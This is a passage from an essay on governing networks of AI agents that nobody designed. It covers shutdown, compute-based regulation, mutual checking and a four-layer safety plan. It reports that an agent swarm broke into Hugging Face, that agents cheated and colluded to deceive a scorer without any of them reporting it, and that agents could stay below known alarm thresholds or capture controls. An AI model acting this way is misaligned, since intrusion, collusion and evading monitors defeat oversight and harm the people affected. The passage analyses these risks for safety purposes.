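A network with many owners may be harder to stop than to sue. OpenAI had started every agent in the July swarm that broke into Hugging Face, so at least one company was in a position to stop them all. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* notes that most current groups of agents work for a single owner, although mixed ones are starting to appear. In a mixed network, each owner can stop only its own agents, and the remaining agents can pass the work to someone else. Routing tasks around missing agents makes a network more useful to its customers but also harder to switch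 off.

A few companies could stop a large part of a network of AI agents, even if nobody designed the whole. If half the agents used one company's model on its own computers, the company could cut them all off in minutes, but it couldn't do this to agents running on downloaded weights. So the claim that nobody could correct an undesigned system is fairly weak for a network built on hosted models and much stronger for one built on open-weight models.

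A system with an off switch may also be too disruptive to shut down. No sensible government would switch off a whole electricity grid, for example, because so many people depend on it. In Critch's third version, some people ask governments to shut down the production web, but governments could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and everyone who depended on them.

Someone also has to notice the problem while it is small, which is hard when there is no clear moment at which the network arrives. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* observes, in discussing the Hugging Face swarm, that human institutions mostly investigate after the fact. That swarm left detailed transcripts on one company's systems, but if a network were spread over a thousand companies, each would hold only part of the record.

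### Laws that count one model at a time

European law regulates AI at the level of the individual model. Under the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because of its abilities or its number of business users, and it can change the threshold. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also uses a training-compute threshold, set at 10²⁶ FLOP.

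Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about fifty times the computation set as the European threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 97% of the threshold, Marin 535B-A23B 27%, and Covenant-72B 5%. A network could run millions of copies of the last three models without triggering the presumption, because the threshold covers only the computation used to train each model, not what the copies do afterwards.

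The network could use a very large amount of computation while running. A model performs roughly two operations per active weight for each token it generates. If the network used a model with 50 billion active weights and generated 10¹³ tokens a day, about as many as OpenAI can generate, it would use 10²⁴ FLOP a day and reach the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP every ten days.

Lowering the threshold would cover more models, but the Act would still regulate each one separately. Its duties fall on providers, which are roughly the people or companies that develop a model or system and put it on the market under their own name. If thousands of companies' agents start hiring one another, nobody has put the resulting network on the market. The Act would still apply to any frontier models in the network, and it has separate rules for sensitive uses such as recruitment, whatever the size of the model, but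 nobody would have a clear duty to test the network as a whole.

### The case that many systems are safer than one

There is also a reasonable case for preferring a superintelligence that nobody designed as a whole. If one company built a single superintelligence, its managers might gain power over everyone else, or lose power to the machine. If there are many systems with different owners, a mistake in one need not be fatal, and the others can resist any system or owner that tries to take over.

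Drexler argued in 2019 that people could have AI services check each other. If several superhuman systems reviewed the same design, they would all have to tell compatible lies to deceive the user. Drexler thought people could prevent this by choosing systems with different training, knowledge and tasks, and by limiting contact between them. Evans and colleagues likewise want to move from training each model to behave well towards building institutions with checks and balances. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) similarly expect that AGI may come from societies of agents, and that people will have to learn to govern and live within them.

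Tomašev and colleagues add that a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI because regulators can watch and restrict what passes between agents. Anyone with access can read a message that asks another agent for a password, and a regulator could forbid an agent that runs code from contacting one that holds medical records. With a single model, nobody yet knows how to read a goal from its weights or forbid one part of the weights from using another.

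Checking, like voting, works much better if the systems are different. Suppose three AIs check every transaction, and each misses 10% of the fraudulent ones. If they miss them independently, only 0.1% of frauds get past all three. But if the AIs share a blind spot that hides 5% of frauds from all of them, slightly more than 5% get through, about fifty times as many.

Shared faults are also hard to spot because operators see several systems confidently agreeing, so "systemic failure presents as successful corroboration," as the Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* puts it. Most of a future network seems likely to run on copies of a few models, which would give it far fewer independent checks than agents. Using models from different companies would help, although these models have learned from much of the same text and sometimes from one another's output.

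Agents can also choose not to check each other. Some of DeepMind's 100 agents objected to cheating, but investigators who searched transcripts from the July swarm found no agent that reported it to a human. Drexler's conditions would probably have helped, since the July agents were nearly all copies of one model, could talk freely and had a common interest in deceiving the scorer. But companies have good commercial reasons to break those conditions, because agents that share a model, remember past dealings and talk freely are more useful.

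DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has suggested adding a specialised checker to swarms. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis float ‘hall monitor-type’ AI* quotes him calling it a "prefect" that would keep the other agents on track. A monitor with no stake in the group's task seems more reliable than a fellow agent that has a stake in it. The monitor would still need to avoid sharing the agents' blind spots, and somebody would have to read its reports. Nobody read the complaints from DeepMind's agents until the experiment was over.

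Messages are easy to inspect only if they mean what they appear to mean and someone can collect them, so hidden signals and private company records both make inspection harder. How easily a network can be governed therefore depends a great deal on how people build it, which is a problem when nobody set out to build the network.

The protection that comes from spreading power among many owners may not last either. A company that coordinated agents slightly better than its rivals could use the profits to buy more computing power and extend its lead.

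### Four layers of safeguards

Tomašev and colleagues set out the most detailed plan for keeping such networks safe in their paper on distributional AGI safety. The plan has four layers, so that one may stop what another misses. If each layer failed to stop 10% of dangerous events, and the failures were independent, one event in 10,000 would get past all four.

The first layer is market design, the rules under which agents do business. Agents would operate in a sandbox, a controlled environment separated from the open internet, banks and critical infrastructure, and anything entering or leaving would pass through monitored gates. Each agent would have a cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner, and a tamper-resistant log would record its actions. If trading between agents surged, automatic circuit breakers could slow the agents or pause all but essential activity, much as stock exchanges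 suspend trading in a crash.

The market would also make harmful behaviour expensive. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of an agent that fills a shared database with text that is 95% redundant, which makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone else. That agent would pay a high fee, while one that added new and verified information would pay little. For risky jobs, an agent would deposit a bond and lose it if an independent AI judge found that it had acted maliciously or carelessly. Suppose cheating would earn the agent $1,000 and the judge catches one cheat in five. If a caught agent keeps what it gained, the bond has to exceed $5,000 to make cheating unprofitable on average. Weak detection requires very large bonds, which small firms may not be able to afford.

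The second layer, baseline agent safety, sets minimum standards for each agent. An agent would have to resist manipulation by other agents, keep a record that people can audit, work inside its own sandbox and stop when an authorised overseer tells it to. Stopping it properly also means finding every task it has passed to other agents, because they would otherwise continue the work.

Monitoring and oversight form the third layer. Software would monitor for sudden jumps in what a group of agents can do, particularly if the group was also gathering resources. Tomašev and colleagues want some of the alarm thresholds to be secret and changeable, because agents that knew the thresholds could stay just below them. Independent human overseers would have the power to intervene, testers would regularly attack the system to find weaknesses, and investigators would have tools to trace a failure to its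 cause.

The fourth layer is regulation from outside the market. It includes liability rules, common standards, limits on how much computing power one group can accumulate, and international agreements that deny dangerous agents a safe haven. Insurers would charge more to cover riskier agents and could refuse to cover the riskiest, which would keep those agents out of any market that required insurance.

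Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed measures have weaknesses and that many don't exist yet. A sandbox with no gates would be safe but nearly useless, since agents create value by affecting the real world, but a dangerous capability could escape through any gate. The people who approve important actions could be manipulated or have too many to review. Safety checks also take time and money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones unless customers will pay extra for a safety certificate.

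The layers are also less independent than the one-in-10,000 calculation assumes. Reputation, bonds, monitoring, insurance and liability all depend on knowing which agent did what and who owns that agent, so someone who could forge identities would weaken several layers at once.

The Russian technology site iXBT described a very similar proposal on 1 December 2026, in *Учёные Google DeepMind предложили готовить защиту от коллективного сверхинтеллекта*. Its source appears to be this paper, first published a year earlier, since the topic and the named scientists match. But iXBT groups the measures into three levels, called detection, containment and accountability. According to iXBT, the scientists acknowledge that identifiers can be copied and forged, that watching every interaction may cost too much, and that there is no convincing evidence yet of a network with the breadth of general intelligence.

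Some money is now available to develop and test such measures. On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million for researchers, jointly with Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and with support from Google.org. Ten million dollars is half of what Arcee AI spent on training one open-weight model. The call for proposals covers realistic test environments, how agent networks behave, the security of identity and reputation systems, and ways to monitor and control agents already in use. Technion's *Schmidt Sciences* (2026), a notice about the call, lists the paper by Tomašev and colleagues among three that inspired it. Google DeepMind says nobody yet has the tools to predict or measure sudden changes in what large groups of agents can do.

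### Who could impose the safeguards

Most of these safeguards assume that somebody is in charge of the market and can build the sandbox, register the identities and decide when to pause trading. Pierucci and colleagues propose a "governance graph", a formal map of who may act, what others can observe, which actions carry penalties and how evidence is reviewed. It would let officials correct agents while they work, without relying on training alone. But someone would still have to adopt the rules and enforce them.

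A company can impose rules on a system that nobody runs. Visa, Mastercard and other card companies require shops worldwide to meet a common security standard, and a shop that refuses risks losing the ability to take cards. The companies that host leading models, rent out computing power or process payments could set similar conditions for agents. There are few such companies, so governments could require them to do this without having to find every agent's owner.

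This would work best on agents that need those companies. Someone with a downloaded model and their own hardware could stay outside the system, and agents can find channels that nobody meant them to use, as the July swarm did. Countries might also compete for business by offering looser rules, as they do in Critch's story. But outsiders would lose customers and partners, so the rules could still keep the largest network inside the system.

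Rules of this kind would partly give the network a designer. Whoever controlled the identity register and the circuit breakers could exclude a competitor or stop a large part of the economy. Tomašev and colleagues call this the risk of capture, and warn that powerful people, or the network itself, might take over the controls and use them as weapons. Dividing the controls would reduce this risk. One body could register identities, another could order a pause, and a court could review both, but each extra approval would delay stopping agents that act in seconds.
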